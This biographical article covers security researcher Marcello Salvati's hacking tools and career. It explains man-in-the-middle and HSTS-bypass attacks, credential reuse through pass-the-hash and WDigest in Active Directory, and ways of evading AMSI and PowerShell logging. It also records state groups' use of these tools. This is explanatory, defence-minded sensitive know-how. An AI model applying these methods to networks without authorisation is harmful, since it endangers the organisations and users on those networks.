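# Marcello Salvati (byt3bl33d3r): from open-source hacking tools to AI security research

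## Career outline and the first tool, MITMf

Marcello Salvati, who publishes under the name byt3bl33d3r, is a security researcher. He wrote several open-source programs for testing the security of company networks, including MITMf, CrackMapExec and SILENTTRINITY, and later turned to studying flaws in the software used to build and run AI systems. For about five years he worked at firms that sell penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses.

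A red team does something similar, but imitates a real attacker over a longer period, often without the defenders knowing. Both kinds of tester tend to start with limited access, such as one employee's laptop or one guessed password. In the next stage, called post-exploitation, they explore the network, collect more passwords and try to reach more important machines. In a company that runs on Windows, much of this involves Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions. An intruder with administrator rights there can control nearly everything else, which helps explain why Salvati spent so much of his later effort on it.

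### Career

Most public information about Salvati's career comes from his short conference speaker biographies. He used them mainly for jokes, so they give few dates, but from 2016 on they usually name his employer.

The earliest biography is *Marcello Salvati*, the speaker page for the 2015 Asian edition of Black Hat, a large series of security conferences. It describes him as a "slightly paranoid IT security enthusiast/researcher" and names no employer. The page for the American edition later that year used almost the same text but added that he was fond of "being in the middle", a pun on the man-in-the-middle attack that his first tool automated. The page for the 2016 Asian edition described him as "now a full time security consultant" at Coalfire, an American security firm. The "now" suggests that he had joined since the previous summer.

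In 2017 Black Hat again listed him as a security consultant, this time without naming his firm, and gave Active Directory as his new favourite subject. He was still at Coalfire, or at its testing arm Coalfire Labs, when he appeared on episode 542 of the podcast Paul's Security Weekly. SC Media's *Marcello Salvati, Coalfire Labs* gives his title as senior security consultant, but the page is undated.

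By August 2019 Salvati had moved to Black Hills Information Security, a penetration-testing company. Black Hat listed him that month as a security analyst there and credited John Strand with hiring him. Salvati (2019) used the same biography a month later at the 44CON conference, in *BYOI (Bring Your Own Interpreter) payloads*. He was still at Black Hills on 4 February 2021, when the podcaster Brian Johnson interviewed him on 7 Minute Security. In *Interview with Marcello Salvati*, Johnson (2021) says they discussed Porchetta Industries, the venture Salvati had started to help developers of open-source hacking tools find sponsors.

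After a gap of two and a half years, InfoconDB's *SpamChannel* (2023) lists a talk by Salvati on 11 August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. In the programme, he called himself "Hacker & Entrepreneur" and named no company. The talk showed how to send email that appeared to come from any of more than two million domains, by abusing a partnership between the internet company Cloudflare and a large email-sending service. The forged messages could get past SPF and DMARC, which receiving mail servers use to check whether a sender may use a domain. Axios' *An email security vendor is leaving 2M domains open to phishing hacks* (2023) reported the research the same day and described Salvati as an independent security researcher.

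A security vendor's alert from the following month, Solace Global's *Do you use MailChannels?* (2023), instead describes him as "affiliated with Rapid 7", another security company. Axios received the research before anyone else and probably got its description from Salvati himself, so its account deserves more weight than a vendor's summary written weeks later.

By May 2024, Salvati's GitHub profile listed his employer as Protect AI, which specialises in securing AI software. The most recent evidence is *Marcello Salvati*, his author page on the blog of huntr, Protect AI's bug bounty scheme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. He introduces himself there as a threat researcher at "Protect AI (acquired by Palo Alto Networks)", so he seems to have stayed on after the acquisition.

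The exact dates of these moves are missing. If Axios was right, he left Black Hills between February 2021 and August 2023, and joined Protect AI in the nine months after the DEF CON talk. "Entrepreneur" may refer to Porchetta Industries, but it is unclear whether that was his full-time job between Black Hills and Protect AI.

### How MITMf worked

MITMf, short for Man-In-The-Middle Framework, predates every job on this list. *Framework for Man-In-The-Middle attacks*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 7 July 2014.

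The name describes the attack. A laptop in an office or café reaches the internet through a router, and it needs the router's hardware address to send it data. It gets this address by sending a request over the local network using a protocol called ARP. ARP doesn't verify replies, so another machine on the network can reply as if it were the router. The target then starts sending that machine all its traffic, as Kali Tools' *SSLstrip (SSLStrip+)* describes. The machine passes the traffic on, so the connection keeps working and the user notices nothing, but whoever runs the machine in the middle can read and change any unencrypted data.

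Besides ARP, MITMf could exploit DHCP, DNS (the service that turns a site's name into a numerical address), and two older protocols, LLMNR and NBT-NS. A machine that joins a network requests its settings through DHCP, and a false reply can point it at the wrong router. When DNS cannot find a name, a Windows computer may ask its neighbours through LLMNR and NBT-NS, and any neighbour can answer. The computer may then try to log in to the impostor, giving away material from which an attacker can work out a password. Defenders can turn off LLMNR and NBT-NS and use network switches that check ARP and DHCP replies. A VPN also helps because it encrypts traffic before it reaches the local network.

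Once MITMf had intercepted a user's traffic, its plugins determined what happened to it. In the project's README, *Framework for Man-In-The-Middle attacks*, byt3bl33d3r set out to build a "one-stop-shop" that would make up for the shortcomings of older programs such as Ettercap. An early version of the README, which survives under the same title in someone else's copy of the project, lists fourteen plugins, and the final version lists eighteen. Several altered web pages on their way to the user. They could insert code, log what the user typed, or replace a program during download with a version containing a back door. Others stole login sessions or set up a fake sign-in page like those used by hotels. One, Upsidedownternet, turned pictures upside down.

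In a later README, byt3bl33d3r reported building a file-sharing server, a DNS server and a component that extracted passwords and login exchanges from passing traffic into the framework. That component covered old unencrypted services such as FTP and Telnet, as well as NTLM and Kerberos, the protocols Windows machines use to prove their identity in an Active Directory network. From version 0.9.8, users could write their own short filters to change any kind of traffic, and could adjust settings during an attack.

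### Why the HSTS bypass was only partial

Tampering with web pages works only if the pages travel unencrypted. On a site that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, a machine in the middle receives only scrambled data and cannot easily pose as the site, because it lacks the site's certificate. In 2009 the researcher Moxie Marlinspike presented SSLstrip, a tool that gets around this. As charlesreid1's *SSLStrip* explains, people rarely type "https" themselves. They usually reach an encrypted page from an unencrypted one, through a link or an automatic redirect. SSLstrip rewrites the link so that the user's browser stays on plain HTTP, while the tool keeps an encrypted connection to the real site that looks normal from the site's end.

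The industry responded with a standard, *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012), that lets a site require browsers to use only HTTPS for a stated period. The site sends this instruction over a secure connection. The browser then converts every insecure address for that site, including links rewritten by SSLstrip, into a secure one before it sends anything. It also ends the connection on any certificate error and doesn't let the user click past the warning.

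In *OFFENSIVE*, his slides for Black Hat Asia 2014, the Spanish security auditor Leonardo Nve Egea (2014) pointed out a gap in HSTS, which works by domain name. His tool, SSLstrip+, therefore changed both the protocol and the domain name in a link, so that the browser had no HSTS rule for the resulting host. Because the altered name did not exist, LeonardoNve noted in the tool's README, the attacker also needed a DNS server to reverse the change. MITMf combined a modified SSLstrip proxy and a DNS server in one program.

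Salvati accurately called this a "partial" bypass, because it needs an unencrypted page to work on. If the browser already has a rule for the address the user types, it goes straight to HTTPS and the proxy never gets a link to rewrite. The attacker has to intercept the user earlier, either on an unprotected page that links to the protected site or on a first visit, before the browser has learned the rule. Hodges and colleagues had acknowledged in the standard itself that first visits are vulnerable.

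A site can also extend its rule to every subdomain. According to Xerosploit's *HTTP/HTTPS*, a copy of old documentation for the rival tool Bettercap, the trick worked because most HSTS rules covered a single host name, so they did not apply to an invented subdomain. Hodges and colleagues had warned of a similar attack in 2012, in which an attacker leads a browser to a made-up subdomain to steal cookies, and gave this as a reason for the option to cover subdomains. The option does not help against a look-alike name outside the site's own domain, which is what SSLstrip+ uses, according to charlesreid1. The main protection against that is never to give the attacker an unencrypted page.

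Browser makers tried to address this with preload lists of sites that the browser treats as HTTPS-only from the start. These lists already existed in 2014, but few sites used HSTS. Selvi (2014), in *Bypassing HTTP Strict Transport Security*, named Twitter, PayPal and Google as exceptions. The original SSLstrip was therefore still enough on most of the web, and Nve's extension mattered only for a few large sites, which were also the most attractive targets.

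Coverage was still uneven nine years later. *HSTS preload adoption and challenges* (2023), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, checked the most visited domains. YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram were all on Chrome's preload list, but google.com was not on the list and sent no HSTS instruction. Facebook's and Twitter's instructions left out the option for subdomains. To join the list now, a site must cover all its subdomains and commit to HSTS for at least a year.

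None of this protected the Windows computers that MITMf also targeted. HSTS applies to web browsers and has no effect when a computer queries others on its network for a file server and tries to log in to whichever one replies.

### Borrowed code and replacement by Bettercap

Salvati's contribution to MITMf was mostly to make a dozen separate tools run as one, and he was open about what he had taken from others. In the early README he described the tool as "completely based on sergio-proxy", an existing program that he wanted to revive and update. He credited Nve for SSLstrip+ and Krzysztof Kotowicz for a method of poisoning a browser's stored pages, and cheerfully admitted that the code for tampering with DNS "was stolen" from a project by Dan McInerney. Responder, which answers the Windows name requests, came from the security group SpiderLabs. In the last README he described the framework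 as almost completely rewritten, though still based on sergio-proxy.

Nve emptied the repository that held his original code. The README of a preserved copy, which kandi's *sslstrip2* reproduces, attributes this to laws against possessing and publishing hacking tools. That explanation comes from whoever kept the copy, and Nve may have had other reasons.

A developer called evilsocket released a competitor, Bettercap, on 25 July 2015, about a year after MITMf. evilsocket's *Bettercap* gives much the same motive as Salvati's, that Ettercap had aged badly and a single attack required too many separate programs. Bettercap's documentation, of which Xerosploit includes a copy, calls one of MITMf's methods for redirecting traffic "completely useless".

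Bettercap then pulled ahead with version 2.0, a complete rewrite in the programming language Go. Evilsocket's *All Hail Bettercap 2.0, One Tool to Rule Them All* (2018) announced it on 27 February 2018. According to Bettercap's developer, the old version handled five or six connections a second, while the new one handled hundreds on cheap hardware. The new version came as a single file, ran on Windows and macOS as well as Linux, and also covered Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

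Salvati last changed MITMf six months later, on 28 August 2018. The README now opens with a notice that updates have ended. He wrote there that MITMf had met a need that many other tools had since filled, and that users "should probably be using Bettercap", which he called far more complete and better maintained. The timing suggests that Bettercap's rewrite may have prompted him to stop, but his interest had already moved to Active Directory by 2017, and he might have stopped anyway.

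*NetHunter Man In The Middle Framework*, a page by re4son in the documentation for NetHunter, the mobile edition of the security testers' operating system Kali Linux, still described the project in June 2025. In January 2025 Ecosyste.ms listed 3,585 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to bookmark, along with 1,053 copies made by other developers and 135 unresolved issues. The README's "How to fund my tea & sushi reserve" section gave three cryptocurrency addresses for donations.

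## CrackMapExec and Porchetta Industries

Salvati created the CrackMapExec repository on 14 August 2015, according to Ecosyste.ms, thirteen months after the one for MITMf. MITMf could capture a user's login details on a local network. CrackMapExec was for the next stage, when a tester has a working username and password and needs to know what they give access to.

### What CrackMapExec automated

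In an organisation that uses Active Directory, most computers accept any employee's account because they check passwords with a central server called the domain controller. The account's rights vary by machine. It may have access to a few shared folders on one server and full administrator rights on a laptop, perhaps because a technician granted them years ago to fix a printer. In a network of thousands of machines, even the IT department may not know about all of these rights, and a tester working by hand would have to log in to every machine to find them.

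CrackMapExec tried an account on a range of addresses and marked every machine where the account had administrator rights with a yellow "Pwn3d!". It also accepted password hashes, the scrambled form in which Windows stores passwords. For some kinds of login, Windows accepts the hash instead of the password, so a tester who has copied a hash may not need to crack it.

The program opened up to 100 connections in parallel by default, so one slow machine did not hold up the rest. It also kept a database of credentials. According to the tool's Kali Linux page, the database linked administrator accounts to machines, so the user could look up either from the other. This is useful in post-exploitation because a new machine often yields passwords that open more machines, and a tester in a large network can soon have too many combinations to remember.

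Version 3 added modules in spring 2016. Until then, Salvati had built everything that relied on PowerShell, Windows' scripting language, into the main program. Modules let other people add functions without changing the main program. Xiaoli-小离 (2023), a later contributor, found this more useful than writing separate tools. In *Crackmapexec 6.1.0 和一些杂项*, Xiaoli describes publishing a stand-alone program for testing a flaw in domain controllers, hearing from users that it needed too many settings, and turning it into a CrackMapExec module that did the whole job in one step.

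As with MITMf, other people had done much of the underlying work. In *Getting the goods with CrackMapExec*, byt3bl33d3r (2016) called the program the "glue" between existing attack frameworks. In its README, Salvati thanked "the people who did the hard stuff", naming three tools that had inspired it and several "unintentional contributors" whose code he had used. CrackMapExec relied most on Impacket and PowerSploit. Impacket is a Python library that handles Windows' network protocols, so a program on a Linux laptop can communicate with Windows machines. PowerSploit is a collection of PowerShell scripts for post-exploitation, including a version of Mimikatz, which reads passwords from a Windows computer's memory. *CrackMapExec*, the tool's page on the package index Libraries.io, lists twelve bundled projects, with a heart next to Impacket.

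Salvati also advertised CrackMapExec as hard to notice. It ran code in memory or used functions already present in Windows, an approach Launchpad's project description calls "Living off the Land", so antivirus software had fewer suspicious files to find. That advantage seems to have shrunk over the years. NetExec later replaced CrackMapExec, and its developers turned off its methods for disguising PowerShell code by default because antivirus programs often flagged the disguise itself.

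### The lab demonstration of April 2016

On 9 April 2016, Salvati published a walk-through on his blog that used a small test network. He began with one user account that had no special rights.

Salvati first scanned a block of 256 addresses and found five Windows machines, all in the same domain. Before trying the account on all of them, he used it to read the domain's password policy. Many organisations lock an account after a few wrong guesses, and a tester who ignores this can shut hundreds of employees out of their computers. This network had no limit on wrong guesses, so he could try logins as fast as he liked.

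He then logged in to all five machines and listed their shared folders. The account had administrator rights on one machine, a Windows 10 computer. He used CrackMapExec to see who else was using that computer and found a domain administrator, whose account had control over the whole network. He checked that account's group membership to make sure.

Salvati copied the password hashes of the machine's local accounts, but he wanted the domain administrator's password in readable form. Windows 10 doesn't normally keep readable passwords in memory. Older versions did, to support a login method called WDigest, and an administrator can still turn this behaviour back on, which Salvati did. The change only affects new logins, so he forced the domain administrator's session to end instead of waiting. After the administrator logged in again, the Mimikatz module recovered the password.

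David Kennedy of the security firm TrustedSec had published a similar example a month earlier, on 9 March. In *WMI Post Exploitation* (2016), he said he had "stumbled upon" CrackMapExec and that it had become his favourite post-exploitation tool. Three machines answered his scan, and his password worked on only one, an old Windows 7 computer. Its memory held a domain administrator's password, which he used to copy the password hashes of the domain's accounts from the domain controller. Going by the timestamps in his log, the process took a little over nine minutes.

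### What defenders can learn from it

Both examples exploited weaknesses in how people had set up and used the network rather than software flaws, so installing every available update would not have stopped Salvati or Kennedy.

Salvati's route depended on two mistakes. An ordinary employee's account had administrator rights on a workstation, which let him read the computer's memory. A domain administrator had also logged in to that workstation, which left the administrator's password in memory. Administrators can avoid the second mistake by using their most powerful accounts only on a few well-protected machines and a separate account for everyday support.

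The missing lockout rule would have let Salvati guess passwords quickly, but he already had a valid one, and a correct password doesn't trigger a lockout. A better defence at that stage is to watch for one account logging in to every machine on the network within seconds, which few employees have reason to do. Re-enabling WDigest is another warning sign, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to do it.

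The local hashes that Salvati copied and then set aside are a separate risk. If a company uses the same local administrator password on all its computers, a hash from one may give access to the others. Microsoft's LAPS tool gives each machine its own random password and stores it in Active Directory. Companies still need to limit who can read those passwords, because a later version of CrackMapExec included a module to collect them.

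Salvati and Kennedy appear to have chosen or built their test networks to show the tool at its best, so the examples don't show how common such a path is in real networks. But a company can check its own network, and Launchpad's description recommends CrackMapExec to defenders for reviewing account privileges and finding bad configurations.

### mpgn takes over

Salvati released version 4 in 2017. A developer known as mpgn took over maintenance in 2019 and continued for four years. CrackMapExec's *Releases* page credits mpgn with the move to Python 3 in version 5.0.0, in a note that reads in full, "Python 3! Yay! Thanks @mpgn !" Later versions supported more of the protocols used in company networks and could pass results to BloodHound, a program that maps possible routes to administrator rights.

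By then, many people were contributing to CrackMapExec. Version 5.3.0 included work from thirteen first-time contributors, and version 5.4.0 from nineteen. Ecosyste.ms counts 2,097 changes by 116 people. Most of them contributed a single module or fix, which became important when Salvati and the contributors disagreed over who should get the newest code first.

### Sponsorware and Porchetta Industries

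Salvati had asked for donations in MITMf's README. With CrackMapExec, he tried sponsorware, in which paying sponsors receive new versions first and everyone else gets them later, if at all.

He had made the change by November 2020, when Kali Linux (2020) announced a partnership with him. Kali's users would get each new version of CrackMapExec from a private source 30 days before the general public. Anyone else could sponsor Salvati directly or wait. Kali's developers expected objections, writing, "You may or may not agree with his decision, but we understand his reasoning." They argued that many people relied on his tools and that supporting him would benefit authors and users. The early copies would carry a notice reserving them for Kali users, but Kali relied on people to respect the licence instead of adding technical copy protection.

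A few months later, Kali Linux (2021) reported similar arrangements with the company BC Security and with Joohoi, who wrote the web-testing tool ffuf. Joohoi also gave free early access to anyone who contributed significantly to the code.

Kali did not explain Salvati's reasoning. The closest thing to his own statement is in the notes to his February 2021 interview, where Johnson says Porchetta Industries aims to help tool developers "succeed with their own Github sponsorships". The underlying complaint was probably the familiar one in open source that security firms charge clients for tests that depend on free tools, while the developers of those tools answer bug reports without pay.

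Porchetta Industries, named after an Italian pork roast, was meant for other developers as well as Salvati. Subscribers got access to private repositories with the latest code. Developers got a way to reach sponsors and a shared Discord server. Rawsec, who runs an inventory of security tools, had a channel there alongside many other projects, and he told would-be sponsors they could contact either him or Porchetta.

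Another participant was skelsec, who writes Python libraries for Windows protocols. In release notes for one of them, aiosmb, reproduced by PyUp, he announced that he had merged all changes from the Porchetta version into the public one. This fulfilled "the original promise" that all the code would become public over time, and he asked readers to "pls support us regardless". The model could evidently work as advertised, at least for that library. Skelsec later made his own offer in *Become a sponsor to skelsec*, giving sponsors access to some private repositories for $5 a month and to most of them for $10. He said there that his main goal was to make tools the public could use for free.

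During this period, CrackMapExec's public page carried a notice identifying it as the public repository, with a request to support Porchetta for the latest fixes and features. Version 5.4.0 opened with a banner that read "Exclusive release for Porchetta Industries users". Kali was still distributing that version, with the banner, in May 2025.

It is hard to tell how much money any of this raised. Ecosyste.ms' *porchetta-industries* dates the venture's GitHub organisation to 14 November 2022, at least 21 months after Porchetta became public. In June 2025 Porchetta had three sponsors on GitHub, one organisation and two individuals, with a minimum contribution of $100. But it also sold subscriptions through its own website, so they may have provided a small part of its income. There appears to have been no announcement that Porchetta had closed, and it is unclear how active it still was in June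 2025.

### The split of September 2023

Sometime before September 2023, the newest CrackMapExec code became public again. In a later README, preserved in a copy of CrackMapExec, mpgn dropped the appeal for subscribers and told visitors that they were on the "latest up-to-date repository".

Early that September, mpgn released version 6.1.0 and stepped down. Salvati then reopened the repository and announced in CrackMapExec's *So what happens now?* that he would maintain the project himself "for the foreseeable future". Releases would again go to Porchetta's subscribers first and to the public after a delay. People who contributed meaningfully to the public version would receive a commemorative coin, lifetime access to the private repository, or both.

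Several contributors objected in the replies. One wrote that activity had been "incredible high" as soon as the code was open, with useful bug reports, reviews and discussions. The same person said that under the earlier arrangement, the private version had changed so much by the end of each cycle that some outside contributions no longer fitted, and their contributors would have had to start again. Another wrote, "We were moving pretty fast." A worried user asked whether a favourite tool was "in danger of extinction".

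Xiaoli-小离, who had written much of the new code in 6.1.0, gave an account of the dispute on 11 September. He said that Salvati had come to favour commercialising the code and that mpgn had ended up leaving the organisation. Salvati and the NetExec developers both described mpgn's departure as a retirement, so it is unclear whether the return to sponsorware contributed to it. Xiaoli-小离 had spoken to mpgn privately and said mpgn wanted no further part in managing CrackMapExec.

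Three of the most active remaining contributors, NeffIsBack, Marshall-Hallenbeck and zblurx, continued developing the code under the name NetExec. In the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *NetExec*, they blamed many of the project's development problems on having separate public and private repositories. They wrote that the two versions had been six to eight months apart, which had "heavily reduced community-driven development".

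Salvati's return lasted about three months. He archived the repository on 6 December 2023, making it read-only, according to CrackMapExec's *Discussions*. The reason given in the final README was "the existence of a hostile fork". A fork is a separate project that starts from a copy of the code, and CrackMapExec's standard BSD licence allows anyone to make one if they keep the copyright notice. The NetExec developers also credited Salvati as the original author in the notes for their first release, so "hostile" seems to refer to the competition rather than to any misuse of his work.

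NetExec has since replaced CrackMapExec. Its arrival in Kali Linux was announced in the release notes for version 1.2.0, and according to the notes for version 1.3.0, it received more than 22 code contributions in two weeks. By July 2025, mpgn featured NetExec on his GitHub profile. In November 2026, Kali described it as the continuation of CrackMapExec and carried version 1.5.1, which the same three people maintain. That version supports ten network protocols, up from seven in CrackMapExec 5.4.0.

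### Paying developers or merging their code

Sources disagree about the delay between the private and public versions. Kali promised 30 days in 2020, Xiaoli-小离 wrote of one to two months, and the NetExec developers reported six to eight months. The first two figures describe what sponsors were supposed to get, and the last describes what contributors said they had to work with, so the delay probably grew well beyond the plan.

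A long gap between the private and public versions is a particular problem for a project with many occasional contributors. Someone who wants to fix a bug can only see the public code, but the bug may already be fixed in the private version, or the surrounding code may have changed so much that the new fix no longer works. Salvati's offer of free access did not solve this for newcomers, because they had to make a useful contribution to the old code before they could see the new code. Sponsorware is easier to run when one person writes nearly everything, since there is little outside work to merge.

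The NetExec developers may have overstated the damage, though. The public project still attracted nineteen new contributors for version 5.4.0, which was labelled in its banner as reserved for Porchetta's subscribers. The developers also had a reason to stress the faults of the old arrangement, because they were explaining why they had started a rival project. But the contributors in the discussion thread described the same problem from their own experience, and the people doing much of the work were unwilling to continue on those terms. It is unclear whether any subscription money reached contributors other than Salvati and mpgn.

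Going back to free code did not solve the problem Salvati had set out to address. In the notes for version 1.1.0, the NetExec developers said they "desperately" needed a guide for contributors but had not had time to write one. Three years on, they are still publishing new versions without subscription income.

Exegol, another free project for penetration testers, has tried a different way of raising money. It kept a free tier for learners and hobbyists and added paid tiers for commercial use, premium features and direct support. People who contribute code or documentation, test the software or help other users can earn discounts of up to 100%. Charging for commercial use puts the cost on the firms that profit from the tool, and the developers can do this without withholding the newest code from volunteers who want to improve it.

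## SILENTTRINITY and attackers' use of public tools

When mpgn took over CrackMapExec in 2019, Salvati was already working on another problem, which was that Microsoft had made PowerShell much easier to monitor. Testers had relied on PowerShell for years because it let them send a script to a compromised computer and run it in memory, without leaving a file behind. Windows could now log the scripts that PowerShell ran, and the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) passed each script to the computer's antivirus program for inspection.

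Salvati spoke about this on 5 October 2018 at DerbyCon, an American hacker conference. According to the programme entry, *IronPython... omfg* (2018), the new protections could sometimes "completely shut down" malicious PowerShell tools. At 44CON a year later, Salvati said PowerShell attacks were in "Zombie Mode".

Many testers and some attackers were switching to C#, another Microsoft language. C# and PowerShell both use .NET, a software platform built into Windows, so they can do much the same things to a computer. But C# code has to be compiled into a program file before it can run. In *Red Teamer's Cookbook*, an article for Black Hills, Salvati called this step a potentially "huge time sink" for a red team. Testers could automate the compiling, but that took a lot of setup.

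### Bring Your Own Interpreter

An interpreter runs a script directly from its text, so the script doesn't have to be compiled first. .NET supports many languages besides C#, including scripting languages from outside developers, and a program in one .NET language can host another. A small C# program can therefore carry an interpreter for a language resembling Python, receive scripts over the network and run them in memory. These scripts can use the same .NET functions as PowerShell scripts, but PowerShell's logs don't record what they do. Salvati named this technique Bring Your Own Interpreter, or BYOI.

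He did not claim to have invented the idea, and pointed out that several older tools already embedded the PowerShell engine in a C# program. Shaver had also given a talk on 8 March 2018, seven months before DerbyCon, about using IronPython, a version of Python for .NET, with Empire (*Building an Empire with (Iron)Python*, 2018). Empire is a widely used attack framework originally built around PowerShell.

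Salvati started with IronPython too, but found that it had trouble calling Windows' lower-level functions when it ran purely from memory. After a long search he settled on Boo, an obscure language with Python-like syntax that could make those calls from memory. Someone at his DEF CON demonstration later told him that Boo had started as a scripting language for the Unity game engine.

Salvati saw flexibility as BYOI's main advantage. A tester could keep scripts as plain text on a server, edit them during a job and run the new version immediately. BYOI was also hard to detect. In his lab, Salvati ran Boo code containing a harmless test phrase that AMSI should always flag. No alert appeared, even though he was using the latest Windows 10 at the time, with Microsoft's antivirus and PowerShell logging switched on.

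The main drawback was that testers could no longer use the many attack tools others had written in C#. Loading such a tool from inside a script could trigger AMSI, which had covered .NET programs since .NET 4.8, so somebody had to rewrite the tool in the embedded language. Rewriting in Boo was easier because a free program could translate C# into it. Salvati converted Seatbelt, a tool of nearly 7,000 lines, in 20 to 30 minutes. He estimated that doing it by hand would have taken weeks.

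Salvati thought defenders had no simple, reliable way to detect BYOI, and advised them to combine several weaker methods. They could watch for .NET programs that load the components of a scripting language, restrict which programs may run, and keep PowerShell's protections on. Microsoft could add antivirus signatures for the common interpreters, though he called that "just a band-aid" because an attacker could alter the interpreters. He would have preferred a setting in .NET to turn off embedded scripting languages, but wasn't sure it was possible.

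### How SILENTTRINITY worked

SILENTTRINITY, which Salvati released at the end of his DerbyCon talk, put the idea into practice. It is a command-and-control framework, which an operator uses to direct programs running on compromised machines. The programmer David Tavarez, who saw the talk and later contributed code, outlined how the first version worked. A small starter program on the target computer contacted the operator's server, downloaded what it needed and waited for a job. Each job arrived as an IronPython script, which the program ran before sending the output back over an encrypted connection.

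Later versions used Boo for the jobs and added features for teams. According to the *SILENTTRINITY* README (byt3bl33d3r, 2018), several operators could work together, and each could control more than one server. The framework also logged every action, which helps a red team tell its client exactly what it did. Salvati encouraged users to write their own modules, since he was "just one person developing this mostly in my spare time".

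Salvati spent much of the next year promoting BYOI. He released a large SILENTTRINITY update live during the webcast *Endpoint Security Got You Down?* on 14 February 2019 (Salvati, 2019). He also demonstrated the framework at DEF CON, where he showed that one interpreter could run inside another, which he called "engine inception". On 8 September, he returned to DerbyCon with a talk on BYOI in general, *Red Team Level over 9000!* (Salvati, 2019), and four days later he spoke at 44CON. Strand and Salvati (2019) presented almost 50 new modules on 1 October in *In-Depth SILENTTRINITY Demo, Explanation & Walkthrough*.

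The last change to the repository dates from 6 December 2023, the day Salvati archived CrackMapExec.

### DeathStar and OffensiveNim

Salvati's 2017 tool DeathStar automated the kind of work that testers did step by step with CrackMapExec. It started from one ordinary account and used Empire to look for common mistakes in an Active Directory network, combining them until it had a domain administrator's rights. In his talk *Building the DeathStar*, Salvati (2017) said that such work had become repetitive in 95% of the networks he tested.

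OffensiveNim is a collection of code examples in Nim, a little-known programming language. In the GitHub README, Salvati called them "My experiments in weaponizing Nim". Unlike BYOI, they involve compiled code. Nim programs need no separate runtime, so they can be fairly small. Lukas Donaubauer of the security company SEC Consult found the collection in 2022. He says in *Nimpostor* that it was one of his first sources on the subject, and he went on to write a Nim program for a command-and-control framework.

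### What attackers did with Salvati's code

The first known malicious use of SILENTTRINITY came six months after its release. On 2 April 2019, the Russian security company Positive Technologies noticed an Excel file disguised as a parcel notification from the Croatian postal service. The company's *IronPython, darkly* describes the attack, which targeted the Croatian government. Opening the file and allowing its macros to run set off a chain of downloads that appeared to end with Empire. Within hours the researchers found a second, nearly identical file, but it led to a program whose debugging information included the folder name SILENTTRINITY.

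Somebody uploaded that program to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus engines, on the day of the attack. None flagged it then, but some did a few days later. The attack may still have been detectable at the time, because security software can also watch what a program does in memory. Croatia's information security bureau issued a public warning the day after the attack, having found traces on several government systems.

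The attackers had copied much of the rest of their code from public websites and did not seem to understand all of it. The first file did not start its malicious script until the computer restarted, which the researchers took to be an oversight. The researchers also found similar files from August 2018, before SILENTTRINITY was public, so the attackers added Salvati's framework to a campaign that was already under way.

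The American non-profit MITRE runs ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods and tools. The catalogue's entry for the framework, *SILENTTRINITY* (2022), mentions only this campaign and attributes it to "unidentified cyber actors". The rest of the entry lists what the software can do, such as recording keystrokes, taking screenshots and disabling AMSI, but this is not evidence that attackers used all those functions.

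Far more attackers appear to have used Salvati's earlier tool. The ATT&CK entry for CrackMapExec names five groups:

| Group | Usual description |
|---|---|
| APT39 | Iranian espionage group |
| MuddyWater | Iranian espionage group |
| Dragonfly | Russian state group known for targeting energy companies |
| Ember Bear | Russian state group active against Ukraine |
| FIN7 | Criminal group that attacks companies for money |

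The entry also lists Cutting Edge, a campaign in which suspected Chinese spies began exploiting flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products in late 2023. The entry gives little detail about how much any of these attackers relied on CrackMapExec, but all of them needed another way into the network before they could use it.

### Turla's version of the same idea

Turla, a Russian espionage group that broke into US military systems in 2008, faced the same problem as the testers and used BYOI without SILENTTRINITY. The security company ESET reported on its research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2019), that Turla had been loading its malware into memory with PowerShell scripts. Researchers later found that the group was also using IronPython to do this.

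*IronNetInjector*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, explains the newer method. An IronPython script contains encrypted malware and an encrypted injector written in C#. When run with the right key, the script decrypts both, and the injector places the malware inside another program that is already running. The malware was usually ComRAT, one of Turla's backdoors.

Salvati's SILENTTRINITY works by sending a series of scripts to a waiting interpreter, whereas Turla used a script to package ordinary compiled malware. An archive uploaded to VirusTotal suggests that Turla may also have installed a full copy of IronPython on the target's disk, which Salvati had taken care to avoid. MITRE ATT&CK's *IronNetInjector* (2021) lists IronNetInjector as Turla's own set of tools.

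Unit 42 reported no SILENTTRINITY code in IronNetInjector, but found that most of the injector's 2018 version was a script from Empire, another public project, translated into C#. Someone at Turla may have seen Salvati's talk, or Shaver's, but IronPython was also a fairly obvious choice for anyone who wanted .NET without PowerShell.

*IronNetInjector* (Rose, Graham and Krasnov, 2023), a study for the US Air Force Institute of Technology, treats the case as an example of BYOI and examines how well AMSI protects Windows against such attacks. It also demonstrates a new way to disable AMSI from IronPython. Anthony Rose, the first author, is one of Empire's developers. He taught a four-hour workshop on IronPython attacks at DEF CON and described it in *Snakes on a Screen* (2023).

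Empire's developers have since borrowed from Turla in return. Hubbl3 (2025) wrote in *Operator’s Field Guide to Offensive IronPython* that Salvati's article and the leak of IronNetInjector were the two main inspirations for Empire's recent work with IronPython.

### Should testers publish their tools?

Security professionals have argued for years about whether people like Salvati should release such software. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at the security company Mandiant, is one of the best-known critics. In *Security community tools help intruders*, he argues that free tools spare intruders the cost of developing their own and give ordinary criminals abilities that only a few advanced groups once had. They also make it harder to work out who is behind an attack, because anyone could have used them. He doubts that anything will stop testers from publishing their tools,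 but asks them to release advice on detection and protection at the same time.

Supporters reply that testers need realistic tools to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Miessler defended Empire against Bejtlich, arguing that red teams use such tools to convince defenders to take a threat seriously. Supporters also argue that public tools help train newcomers and that capable attackers would develop the same methods anyway.

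Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, found very little evidence for either side of the debate over publishing attack tools. He searched a large malware database for code from dozens of public attack libraries and found many attackers reusing it. But he also used the public code to write signatures that detect malware containing it, which would be much harder if the libraries were private.

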